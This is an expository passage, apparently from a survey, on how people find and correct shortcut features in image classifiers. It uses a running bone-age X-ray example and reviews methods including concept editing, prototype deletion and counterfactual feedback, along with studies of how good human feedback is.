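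Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much a concept's direction depends on the images used to define it. They found directions for 32 concepts twice in the same network, once with each of two public image collections. Both sets of directions detected the concepts reasonably well, but the average cosine similarity between the two directions for a concept was about 0.08, an angle of about 85 degrees. A team that deleted the direction found with one collection would leave most of the direction found with the other.

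Later methods try to limit the damage. Anders and colleagues' own second version adds the shortcut's direction to the activations of images from other classes and continues training the later layers, so that the shortcut no longer predicts one class. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) penalises the model's sensitivity to the direction during a short period of further training:

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a s_k(a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

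Here $s_k$ is the score for class $k$. Because the penalty can apply to one class at a time, the model could ignore tags when scoring the pre-puberty class and still use them for other classes. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) deletes the direction only when a specified condition holds, to protect features that the task needs. For the bone-age classifier, the condition might be that the X-ray appears to have a tag.

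*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares such methods and reports that the penalty generally works better than either version by Anders and colleagues. It also notes that a network can relearn the shortcut in a different direction, which undoes the correction. Anders and colleagues guard against this by training only the layers after the inserted step. The penalty still needs an accurate direction, as *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) stresses after tests on bone-age X-rays and skin lesions.

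These methods can in principle remove a colour cast, which users can't mark by painting over a region, as long as the network's activations contain a usable direction for it. TCAV's failure to detect a background blur showed that this isn't guaranteed.

### Reusing a correction on similar images

Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, found a use for corrections that would otherwise affect only one image. When a person changes a concept value, their program stores the change together with the network's internal description of the image. For each new image, it looks for the most similar stored one and applies the same change if

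$$\lVert z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{stored}} \rVert \le t$$

where $z$ is the internal description and $t$ is a threshold. The program also keeps a record of images on which the model made mistakes. If a new image resembles one of those but there is no correction to reuse, the program can ask a person to check it.

Suppose the tag makes a bottleneck model overestimate the development of a toddler's growth plates, and the radiologist lowers that value. The program can then lower it for the next toddler whose image has the tag, even though nobody has identified the tag as the cause. How far the correction spreads depends on the similarity threshold. If the tag dominates the model's internal description, the program might treat a tagged image of a pre-puberty hand as similar and give it the toddler's growth-plate value. The program also spreads stored mistakes, including changes to values that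 were already right, which some people made in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow experiment.

The memory does not change the classifier's weights, so a hospital can delete a bad correction without retraining. It suits a radiologist who sees that a value is wrong but cannot explain why, whereas pruning suits someone who can name the fault.

### Faults missing from the list

A person can prune, penalise or delete a concept only if somebody has defined it. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a test using only clinical concepts could not distinguish a faulty bone-age model from a normal one. A concept bottleneck model with the same list would have no entry for tags, so a radiologist could not remove that concept, and removing "wrist bones formed" instead would make the model worse.

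Anders and colleagues look for missing entries by grouping the saliency maps of thousands of images. If a network uses a watermark to recognise some garbage trucks, the maps of those trucks highlight the same place and form their own group. The program ranks classes by how distinct their groups are, and a person then inspects the images. In the ImageNet photo collection, this revealed a watermark on photos of garbage trucks and a grey border with a watermark on photos of mountain bikes.

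People still have to inspect the groups because the most distinct one does not always show a fault. For swimming trunks, the two most distinct of 32 groups showed good examples, and the third showed men's bare upper bodies, which the network had used as a shortcut. A class with no distinct groups may also have a shortcut. Once someone has identified a group, its images can be used as examples to define a new concept.

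Extending the list in advance is of limited help, because models and people both perform poorly with long lists. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Using activations from a network trained on scenes instead made no significant difference. They compared how well these classifiers recognised concepts with how well the models being explained recognised their own classes. They used normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images first, adjusted for how common those images are. In a collection of everyday scenes, the median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For birds, the medians were 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for classes.

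One method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to recognise than a bathroom. A network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than toilets probably doesn't identify a bathroom by first finding the toilet. The network's value for "toilet" may partly reflect that the room looks like a bathroom, and pruning that concept would then also remove other evidence that the room is a bathroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes.

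They also asked 125 online workers to mark which concepts appeared in a photograph and predict which of four classes a model had chosen. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised (%) | Median time per photograph (seconds) | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
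| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example images | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

Longer lists of concepts took people more time and made them miss more concepts, without improving their predictions. The advantage of concepts over examples is too small to be meaningful, given how much individual scores varied. When choosing between lists of 4 to 64 concepts, 94 per cent of participants preferred 32 or fewer, even though they knew that longer lists matched the model better.

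This limit applies to what a person has to read, so a model can use more concepts than it displays. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed only the ten concepts with the largest weights. Such a display could miss a shortcut spread over 20 related concepts, because each one's weight may be too small to reach the top ten.

### When an edit does not do what it says

Even a listed concept may not control what its name suggests, because concept values can carry other information, including the shortcut. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) call this concept leakage in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*.

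In the earlier example, pruning lowered the toddler's pre-puberty score from 2.52 to 0.52. But the tag might also raise the value for "developed growth plates" from 0.5 to 1.8, since values in a converted network have no upper limit. Even with the tag's own weight at zero, the score would then be 0.1 × 1.2 + 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.56. This is above infancy's 1.50, so the model would still make the same mistake. The display would correctly show a weight of zero for tags, but the model would still rely on them through the growth plates concept. Rescaling would make this worse by doubling that concept's weight.

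Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, concluded that these models struggle to be as interpretable and as open to intervention as their designers intended. A concept labelled "growth plates" may not measure growth plates, even in an accurate model, because Shi and colleagues' point about random concept values also applies to converted networks. Midavaine and colleagues noticed that a concept's saliency map in such networks often covered the whole object instead of the part the concept named. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose measures that test whether a concept is present in the image and whether the model locates it correctly.

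Designers can reduce leakage by training the two parts of the model separately and passing on only "present" or "absent" for each concept, which leaves little room for hidden information. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) reports that this makes a model much more resistant to leakage but considerably less accurate. This approach also doesn't help if the concept predictor labels growth plates "developed" because of the tag, so the radiologist still has to test an edited model on images with pasted tags.

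### Concepts that other models propose and name

Annotation used to be the most laborious part of building a concept model. A standard bird dataset needs 112 concept annotations for each photograph. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduced this work by taking concept directions from CLIP's text encoder, so typing "stripes" could replace collecting striped images. On the photographs in ten classes, this raised the converted network's accuracy from 77.7 to 83.3 per cent, partly because adding more concepts required no extra annotation. They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

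Language models also made concept lists easy to produce, but Cagliyan and colleagues point out that many systems generate the list from the class names alone. A language model asked what a pre-puberty hand looks like will describe bones and growth plates. Nothing in the class name suggests a hospital tag, so the list omits the kind of feature that a person would want to remove.

Newer methods start from the images or the network. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) extracts recurring patterns from a network's activations, then uses multimodal language models, which process images and text, to name and score them. A tag that the network has learned to use could therefore appear on the list even if no one had suspected it. But the names can be wrong. In *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*, Byrman et al. (2025) re-examined an earlier method of this type and found that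 many of the patterns did not match their assigned names. After they improved the matching, participants in a user study found the new concepts more interpretable, but accuracy fell slightly.

Cagliyan and colleagues use captions instead of a list of concepts. A multimodal model writes several captions for each image, a program deletes any class names from them, and a text classifier predicts the class from the captions alone. Since the classifier never receives the image, a person can read everything it uses and change a prediction by editing the captions. If the captions mention letters in the corner of the film, the radiologist could delete that phrase from all of them and retrain the classifier. If the captions omit the letters, the classifier cannot use them directly, but the letters could still affect how the multimodal model describes the bones.

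Having people check machine-made concepts costs much less than annotating a whole dataset. For *Language in a Bottle* (2022), 477 online workers judged whether proposed concepts were true of their classes and whether the matching images showed them. With three judgements per concept, this cost $2,100. For specialised concepts, a few annotated images can replace the automatic direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 annotated pairs for each of eight clinical concepts to convert a skin-lesion classifier. The converted model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one 94.7 per cent of the time, compared with 96.3 per cent for the original. Once a radiologist knew she needed a "hospital tag" concept, she could define it in an afternoon with the same number of X-rays.

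## Correcting the model through examples and prototypes

A radiologist who cannot describe a classifier's fault may still recognise an image that shows it. She can relabel or remove training images, delete a prototype, judge an altered image, or look for what a group of misclassified images has in common. All of these methods still require someone to work out which part of the image matters.

### Relabelling and removing training images

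The simplest fault in a training image is a wrong label. Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, describe a system called CINCER that looks for wrong labels as new training items arrive. It compares the model's confidence in its own prediction with its confidence in the given label:

$$\mu = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

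Here $\hat{y}$ is the class the model predicts for item $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ is the class on the label. If the difference is above a threshold, 0.2 in the experiments, CINCER treats the item as suspicious. For example, if an X-ray is labelled "infancy" but the model gives infancy a probability of 0.2 and pre-puberty 0.7, the difference is 0.5, so CINCER asks a person to check the X-ray.

It also shows her an older training image that counts against the new label. Among the images labelled pre-puberty, it picks the one whose removal would most raise the probability of infancy for the new X-ray. She can relabel either image or both. The older image helps explain the model's disagreement if the new label is wrong, but may itself be mislabelled if the new label is right.

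The researchers randomly mislabelled 20 per cent of the items in five datasets, two of them image collections, and simulated the person's answers. CINCER corrected between 33 and 80 per cent more labels than the alternatives, one of which had the person check only new items. It found about three quarters of the wrong labels, compared with half for the other methods, and only about 5 per cent of the pairs it presented had no wrong label. Relabelling the older items also produced better models than dropping them.

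CINCER depends on reliable influence estimates to choose a useful older image, and Teso and colleagues found the standard estimates too unstable. The influence formula uses the inverse of $H$, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the model's current weights. The loss curves upwards in every direction at a true minimum, but training a deep network usually stops somewhere else, where the curvature can be negative in some directions. With a single weight, changing the curvature from 0.01 to −0.01 changes its inverse from 100 to −100. A tiny change in the estimated curvature can therefore make a harmful image appear helpful. Wrong labels distort the curvature further.

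Their remedy was to replace $H$ with the Fisher information matrix:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x_k)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x_k)^\top\Big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_y$ runs over the classes, weighted by the model's own probabilities. Because each term is a gradient multiplied by itself, the curvature in $F$ cannot be negative. The full matrix is too large for most networks, so CINCER uses only the part for the top layer. Estimates based on $F$ were generally better than the standard ones at ranking mislabelled items near the top.

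In the hospital tag example, CINCER would find nothing to relabel. It might pair a tagged toddler's X-ray with a tagged pre-puberty hand, and the radiologist would confirm both labels. The toddler's X-ray would then join the training data as evidence against the shortcut. She might notice that both images have a tag, but CINCER gives her no way to report it. Removing a few influential images would also help little. If 400 pre-puberty X-rays have tags and she removes the ten most influential, the model can still learn the shortcut from the other 390. Teso and colleagues suggest measuring the influence of whole groups of images for systematic faults like this.

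The most influential images can also be outliers that look nothing like the image in question. Even when the two images clearly resemble each other, they do not show which shared feature the model used. The researchers suggest adding saliency maps to show this.

### Deleting prototypes and retraining

A prototype stands for a pattern that may occur in hundreds of images, so the person can object to the pattern once. ProtoPDebug, from Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, shows her each prototype with the five or ten training images that match it best. She can mark the prototype as bad, mark it as particularly good, or leave it alone. If it is bad, the program cuts out the region responsible for 95 per cent of the match and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, for one class or for all of them. Patches from good prototypes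 go on a list to keep. The program then retrains the network with two extra terms in the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda_f}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\; q \in F_y} s(p, q) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_r}{v}\sum_{y} \min_{p \in P_y,\; q \in K_y} s(p, q)$$

$P_y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, $F_y$ its forbidden patches, $K_y$ the patches to keep, and $v$ the number of classes. The network uses the similarity score $s$ to compare prototypes with images. The first term penalises the prototype that most resembles a forbidden patch. The second term rewards similarity to the patches in $K_y$, which makes the network less likely to lose them. After retraining, the person inspects the prototypes again and repeats the process until she finds no more bad ones.

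Bontempelli and colleagues planted a fault in a network's training data and compared this feedback with masks as ways to correct it. They took photographs of five bird species and put a coloured square at a random position in the training images of three species. Simulated feedback on three patches, one for each colour, made the network as accurate on photographs without squares as a network that had never seen any. A penalty based on three masks brought no improvement, and even masks for every training image left the network less accurate than the one that had never seen squares. However, a plain coloured square is unusually easy to isolate, and the mask penalty gave inconsistent results when the researchers changed its strength.

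Natural backgrounds were harder because correcting one fault exposed another. For five species from the same collection, the network's first prototypes included branches and sky. After feedback against branches, the network learned a prototype of a chain for one species instead. Two rounds of corrections removed all the prototypes the researchers considered bad. The average F1 score, which combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often its predictions of that class are right, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

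They also tried ProtoPDebug on chest X-rays, where a classifier for COVID-19 relied on markings and other traces of how hospitals had taken the images. The training data had 250 positive and 7,390 negative X-rays, and the test X-rays came from other collections. Correcting the prototypes over several rounds raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the model was still poor. If the score refers to the positive class, labeling every test X-ray positive would give about 0.51.

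### Selecting another final layer

Retraining a network after every round of feedback can take hours, and it may not remove the fault. Proto-RSet, from Donnelly and colleagues, avoids retraining by leaving the prototypes and the rest of the network as they are and changing only the final layer, which assigns a weight to each prototype. Many different sets of weights are almost equally accurate. Close to the best set, $w^*$, the training loss is approximately a quadratic function of the weights, so the sets whose loss is below a limit $\theta$ form an ellipsoid:

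$$\frac{(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*)}{2\,(\theta - \ell(w^*))} \le 1$$

Here $\ell(w^*)$ is the lowest training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to these weights. The final layer's loss has a single minimum that the program can find, which avoids the instability that affected CINCER's influence estimates. Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of network and dataset.

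Deleting prototype $j$ means keeping only the sets of weights in which $w_j = 0$. This slices the ellipsoid with a plane, and the slice is a smaller ellipsoid, so the person can go on deleting prototypes. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every acceptable model uses that prototype, and the program reports this. She can also require a prototype by setting a minimum for its weight. If no acceptable model meets all her requirements, the program can add randomly chosen patches from the training images as new candidate prototypes.

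An invented case with two pre-puberty prototypes shows how the other weights adjust. The first responds to the hospital tag. Both have a weight of 2, the lowest training loss is 0.40, and the limit is 10 per cent higher, at 0.44. The second prototype may also respond to the tag, or it may respond to bones independently of the tag. The corresponding matrices are

$$H_{\text{tag}} = 0.05\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{\text{bones}} = 0.05\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

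The table gives the best remaining model after the radiologist deletes the first prototype.

| What the second prototype responds to | Its new weight | Training loss | Below the limit of 0.44? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag | 3.8 | 0.419 | Yes |
| Bones | 2.0 | 0.500 | No |

In the first case, the program accepts the deletion because the other tag prototype takes its place, so the model relies on the tag nearly as much as before. In the second case, deleting the prototype would remove the fault, but the program rejects the deletion because the tag is so useful on the training data. The limit guarantees performance on images that contain the shortcut, which is not what the radiologist needs.

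Donnelly and colleagues report a real example of such compensation, in which deleting prototype 414 roughly doubled the weight of prototype 415. The two looked fairly different, so 415 was not simply a duplicate of 414. Anyone who deletes a prototype should check which weights have risen and then test the model on images with pasted tags.

When Proto-RSet blocks the deletion of a prototype, the result is hard to interpret. In a classifier of skin lesions, the researchers found that 10 of the 21 prototypes either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet allowed them to delete nine, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. It did not allow them to delete the tenth, and when they did so anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. The tenth prototype may have contained useful information that they did not recognise. It may also have been a shortcut that worked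 on both the training and test images, in which case the drop in accuracy would be no reason to keep it.

### Thirty-one people delete prototypes

To test Proto-RSet with people, Donnelly and colleagues added coloured squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left another 100 species unaltered. The network they trained had 1,509 prototypes. They judged 27 of these to be clearly confounded, meaning that each focused entirely on a square and its three best matches in the training data were also squares.

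The researchers recruited participants online and told them to delete, as quickly as possible, the prototypes that focused entirely on a colour patch. Of the 51 people who finished, they excluded 20 who found two or fewer of the 27 prototypes or deleted more than two from photographs without a square. The remaining 31 deleted 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes.

Participants used only Proto-RSet. The researchers then applied three other methods to the same deletions. The table gives the average computing time (excluding the time people spent looking at prototypes) and the change in accuracy on validation photographs. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

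| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Setting them to zero and retraining the final layer | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug and far more predictable. ProtoPDebug's average change in accuracy was slightly better, but some of its models became much less accurate. Retraining only the final layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet, but it only penalised the deleted prototypes' weights. In a separate experiment with random deletions, some deleted prototypes regained influence after this retraining.

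Deleting the square prototypes did not make the model more accurate on the validation photographs, which had no squares. One likely reason is that a prototype of an orange square matches very little in a photograph without one, so deleting it hardly changes the scores. Photographs of one species with another species' square would have been a better test. People in the study could delete prototypes quickly without damaging the model, but the study does not show that their deletions made its predictions more reliable.

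For one randomly chosen participant who had found all 27 prototypes, the researchers also counted the prototypes in the resulting models that still focused mostly on squares. There were 21 with ProtoPDebug and 7 with Proto-RSet. The participant had not deleted those seven, whereas ProtoPDebug can keep or relearn a pattern that a person has rejected.

The exclusion rule removed 39 per cent of the people who finished because they gave poor feedback, which limits what the study can tell us about human feedback. The rule makes sense for comparing computing times, which requires reasonable deletions, but it makes people look more reliable than they were. Participants also knew that they were looking for colour patches. They deleted 80.8 prototypes on average when only 27 were clearly confounded, which suggests that many people went further than the instructions asked, although some of the other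 prototypes may have relied partly on squares.

### Splitting a mixed prototype

Deleting a prototype works badly when it combines a fault with something useful. If one prototype matches both hospital tags and wrist bones, deleting it removes evidence that the bone-age classifier needs. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to split such a prototype in the prototype network PIP-Net. The person sorts the prototype's ten best-matching image patches into concept A, concept B or "something else". The program copies the prototype, then trains the original on the A patches and the copy on the B patches. The rest of the network stays frozen during this step. Afterward, the program briefly adjusts the two prototypes' weights in the final layer.

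The researchers tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three image collections. A program chose the ten prototypes in each network whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. Participants first judged whether each prototype was inconsistent and, if so, sorted its patches. After each split, they judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the original.

| Images | Judged inconsistent (%) | Judged more consistent after the split (%) | Agreement between people on sorting (%) | Average time (minutes:seconds) |
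|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 | 6:09 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 | 9:45 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 | 7:58 |

Agreement on pets may have been low because some prototypes mixed more than two things and people chose different pairs to separate. The improvement ratings may be too favourable because they came from the people who had just done the sorting, and there was no comparison group whose prototypes the program had split at random.

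In a separate test on birds, automatic splitting raised the average share of a prototype's patches that showed its most common body part from 84 to 90 per cent, without reducing the classifier's accuracy. On computer-generated birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew. Michalski and colleagues did not test whether splitting helps people remove a shortcut. Splitting would give the radiologist a separate tag prototype to delete, but only if she noticed that the original prototype mixed tags with bones.

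### Accepting or rejecting an altered image

A counterfactual image gives the person a before-and-after comparison instead of a set of similar images. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use such comparisons in a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation. The program alters a training image until the classifier predicts a different class. A teacher, who can be a person or another program, then judges whether the alteration has really changed the class. The program adds the altered image to the training data, with the new label if the class has changed and the original label if it has not, then retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

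For the bone-age classifier, the program might paste a tag onto a toddler's X-ray to get the prediction "pre-puberty". The radiologist would reject this change because the bones are still a toddler's, and the tagged X-ray would be added to the training data with the label "infancy". She does not need to name the tag or explain her decision. The method can also work when every tagged X-ray in the original data shows a pre-puberty hand, because it creates the missing tagged X-rays of toddlers.

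Deciding when to stop is hard if the validation images contain the same shortcut. Bender and colleagues therefore use "feedback accuracy", the share of altered validation images that the teacher accepts. As the classifier learns to rely on the right features, the program has to change those features to alter a prediction, so the teacher accepts more of the altered images.

One experiment compared four teachers on simple computer-generated images in which the brightness of a small square determined the class, but the brightness of the background also predicted it and so offered a shortcut. The "oracle" teacher was a network trained on data without the shortcut, the "mask" teacher had access to the square's location, and the "human" teacher was a person. All three improved the classifier after one round, the oracle most. The fourth accepted or rejected images at random, which reduced the classifier's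 accuracy to chance.

This differs from the result in visual question answering, where random regions helped as much as regions people had marked. But random acceptance puts many wrong labels into the training data, so it would do harm even if careful feedback were useless. The researchers also included a fairer comparison, a method that adds altered images without human feedback. It uses a generative model to vary the training images regardless of the classifier's faults.

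The next table compares both with a method that penalises the model's sensitivity to a concept direction. Scores are averages over four groups (images of each class with and without the shortcut), so guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Task and shortcut | Original model (%) | Varied images, no feedback (%) | Concept-direction penalty (%) | Counterfactual feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
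| Smiling; copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Type of ovarian follicle; size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

Counterfactual feedback was best in four of the five tasks, including the one with a copyright tag, which closely resembles the hospital tag. However, all the feedback in this table came from the oracle. Bender and colleagues point out that the competing methods had the advantage of perfect information about which images contained the shortcut. The oracle also had a considerable advantage because it already ignored the shortcut, and a hospital with such a network could simply use it. The human result comes from the simplest images, and a person might have to judge thousands of pairs to match the oracle on real images.

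The quality of the altered images matters at least as much as the teacher. When the researchers replaced their image generator with each of three older ones, the scores on the tissue images were 55.3, 48.4 and 50.8 per cent, no better than the original model's 55.3. On the squares, two of the three left the classifier at 51.1 per cent. A teacher can correct only the faults that the generator exposes, and some generators failed to change the prediction or kept altering the same kinds of feature.

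### Fifty counterexamples

If the radiologist already knows about the tag, she can make counterexamples without a generator by pasting tags onto X-rays of other ages and keeping their labels. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, tested how many such images it takes, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added a faint four-by-four-pixel mark to every training image of an automobile until the network relied on it. They measured shortcut sensitivity, the share of 9,000 test images of other classes whose predicted class changed when the mark was added. It was 0.335, up from 0.012 before the network had seen any marks.

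The correction used 50 images. About half were correctly labeled images of other objects with the mark, and the rest were automobiles without it. In a matched control, the network trained on the same 50 images without the marks, and in another it trained on 50 random images. In every version, the network also continued to train on ordinary images, 5,000 in each of five passes, so that it would not forget what it had learned. The table shows how much shortcut sensitivity fell.

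| Images added | Relevant counterexamples | Same images without the mark | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 images, sensitivity fell from 0.335 to about 0.101. Judging by the control, more than a third of this drop came from further training rather than from the counterexamples. The remaining difference of 0.146 was in the same direction in all five pairs of networks. Accuracy on automobiles also rose from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. Adding another 150 images brought only a small further improvement, and the network was still more sensitive to the mark than it had been originally.

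About 25 marked images are far fewer than the 2,000 masks a hospital might need to paint to cover a fifth of its training data. The comparison is only rough, because the tasks and networks differ and Zhang and colleagues knew exactly which mark to add. No people took part, so the experiment shows how little feedback can be enough once somebody has identified the fault. The approach works best for shortcuts that a person can easily copy into other images. Making a convincing X-ray with a different scanner's texture would be much harder than pasting in a tag.

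### Groups of similar errors

A person who does not know what is wrong with a model can start with a slice discovery tool, which finds groups of similar-looking test images that the model often misclassifies. The person describes what the images in a group have in common, such as "stop signs in snow", and the team can then collect more images of that kind.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions are correct. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 everyday photographs in which a model had tried to detect an object such as an airplane or a giraffe. Some groups came from one of two tools, Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. Each student wrote 12 descriptions, 180 in all, without knowing where each group came from.

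The researchers then used CLIP to help find other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions (%) | Photographs out of 20 that matched the description |
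|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35 | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49 | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73 | 12.9 |

Only Domino helped people write correct descriptions significantly more often than random errors did. People found the groups from both tools easier to describe, but a description that fitted its group well was no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched the description, 60 per cent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 per cent for the two tools overall. The tools look for images with errors, so they may pick out the few snowy stop signs that the model missed and leave out the many it detected.

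People also described the same group differently. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25 per cent of the groups from the two tools and all different for 30 per cent. Similarly, if a group contained misclassified X-rays of toddlers, one radiologist might blame small hands, another dark films and a third tags. If the hospital acted on the first description and collected more untagged X-rays of small hands, it would spend money without breaking the link between the tag and the class. Johnson and colleagues recommend checking a description on new images before acting on it, and suggest that tools should look for images that contradict it.

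AdaVision, a tool from *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), involves users in searching for groups of images on which the model often fails. Users work with topics described in words and keep the groups coherent, while the program steers the search towards failures. The resulting groups had failure rates two to three times as high as those found by Domino. Further training on the failures improved a large classifier on new images from the same groups and on several collections unlike its training data, without making it worse on ordinary test images. The study by Johnson and colleagues ended with the descriptions and did not include further training.

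Like a search that starts from an error table, both approaches miss a shortcut that causes no errors on the available images.

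## How good people's feedback is and which explanations they prefer

Most experiments on updating a classifier use error-free feedback from a program. A radiologist would sometimes paint beside the tag instead of over it, or change a concept value that was already right, and she might give up if she disliked the display. The clearest measurements of such mistakes come from studies where people marked regions of an image.

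### Correcting a box in six seconds

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 713 people saw blurred photographs that each contained one face. A box supposedly marked where a classifier had found the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or click where it should go, and they could not resize it. There was no classifier, and the researchers had placed some boxes exactly on the face, some overlapping it by a quarter, and some missing it completely.

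Accuracy was the share of the true face box that the participant's final box covered. A score of 0.69 could come from boxes that were all shifted sideways by about a third of their width, or from mostly perfect boxes and some complete misses, so it does not mean that 69 per cent of the answers were right.

The table compares people's boxes with the boxes they started from, 60 per cent of which were right. The starting scores follow from how many boxes of each type the researchers used. The second experiment had two sessions, and the table shows figures from the second session only.

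| Supposed model's box | First experiment: before | After feedback | Second experiment: before | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Wrong | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

People greatly improved the wrong boxes, but they also moved some of the right ones off the face. They may have done this partly because they were told to move any box that could be even slightly better. The right boxes got worse mostly on photographs where the face was hard to find. When the original box was right, people's final boxes scored 0.92 and 0.94 on easy photographs in the two experiments, but only 0.67 and 0.74 on difficult ones.

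Whether such feedback is better than accepting every box depends on how many boxes are wrong. The change in the average score is

$$\Delta = e\,(q_w - m_w) - (1 - e)(1 - q_r)$$

where $e$ is the share of wrong boxes, $m_w$ is their average score before feedback, and $q_w$ and $q_r$ are the scores of wrong and right boxes afterwards. With the figures from the first experiment, feedback improves the average only if more than about 26 per cent of the boxes are wrong. If 10 per cent were wrong, the average would fall by about 0.12. People might move fewer boxes if they saw fewer mistakes, and a program could ignore very small moves, so this is only a rough warning. It applies most to a model that already looks at the right place in most images.

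The same error can also do more or less harm depending on whether the box marks something relevant or irrelevant. If the training procedure penalises the model for using anything outside a box around the face, a box that covers 69 per cent of the face trains the model not to use the other 31 per cent. Ghitu and colleagues found that masks covering relevant parts of an image did the most damage. If a radiologist marks a hospital tag as irrelevant and misses by the same amount, the box leaves out part of the tag and covers some blank film instead. That should do less harm.

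Pesenti and colleagues consider the quality of the feedback generally satisfactory. But they did not retrain any models, so their experiments do not show whether feedback of this quality would improve one. They also tested only feedback on regions, and recognizing a face takes no expertise. Deciding whether a model should focus on a bright patch on an X-ray takes medical knowledge, and people may reasonably disagree about it. For *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), five people rated each of 1,050 explanations from a model that did not classify images. The researchers called such ratings highly subjective and discarded the explanations on which the raters disagreed most.

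### Seeing the model's mistakes early or late

Pesenti and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the order of a model's mistakes affects people's feedback. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40 to 80 per cent halfway through for one group, fell from 80 to 40 per cent for another and stayed at 60 per cent for a third. In the second experiment, the change came between the two sessions, after a pretend update, and everyone then saw the same 40 photographs.

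The order made very little difference. Average accuracy was 0.75 or 0.76 in every group of the first experiment and 0.78 in every group of the second. The clearest effect was on difficult photographs with wrong boxes in the first experiment. People who had seen many mistakes early relied on the model slightly less, and their final boxes overlapped the model's by 19 per cent, compared with 24 per cent in the other groups. The photograph's difficulty mattered far more, and people scored 0.88 on easy photographs and 0.62 on difficult ones.

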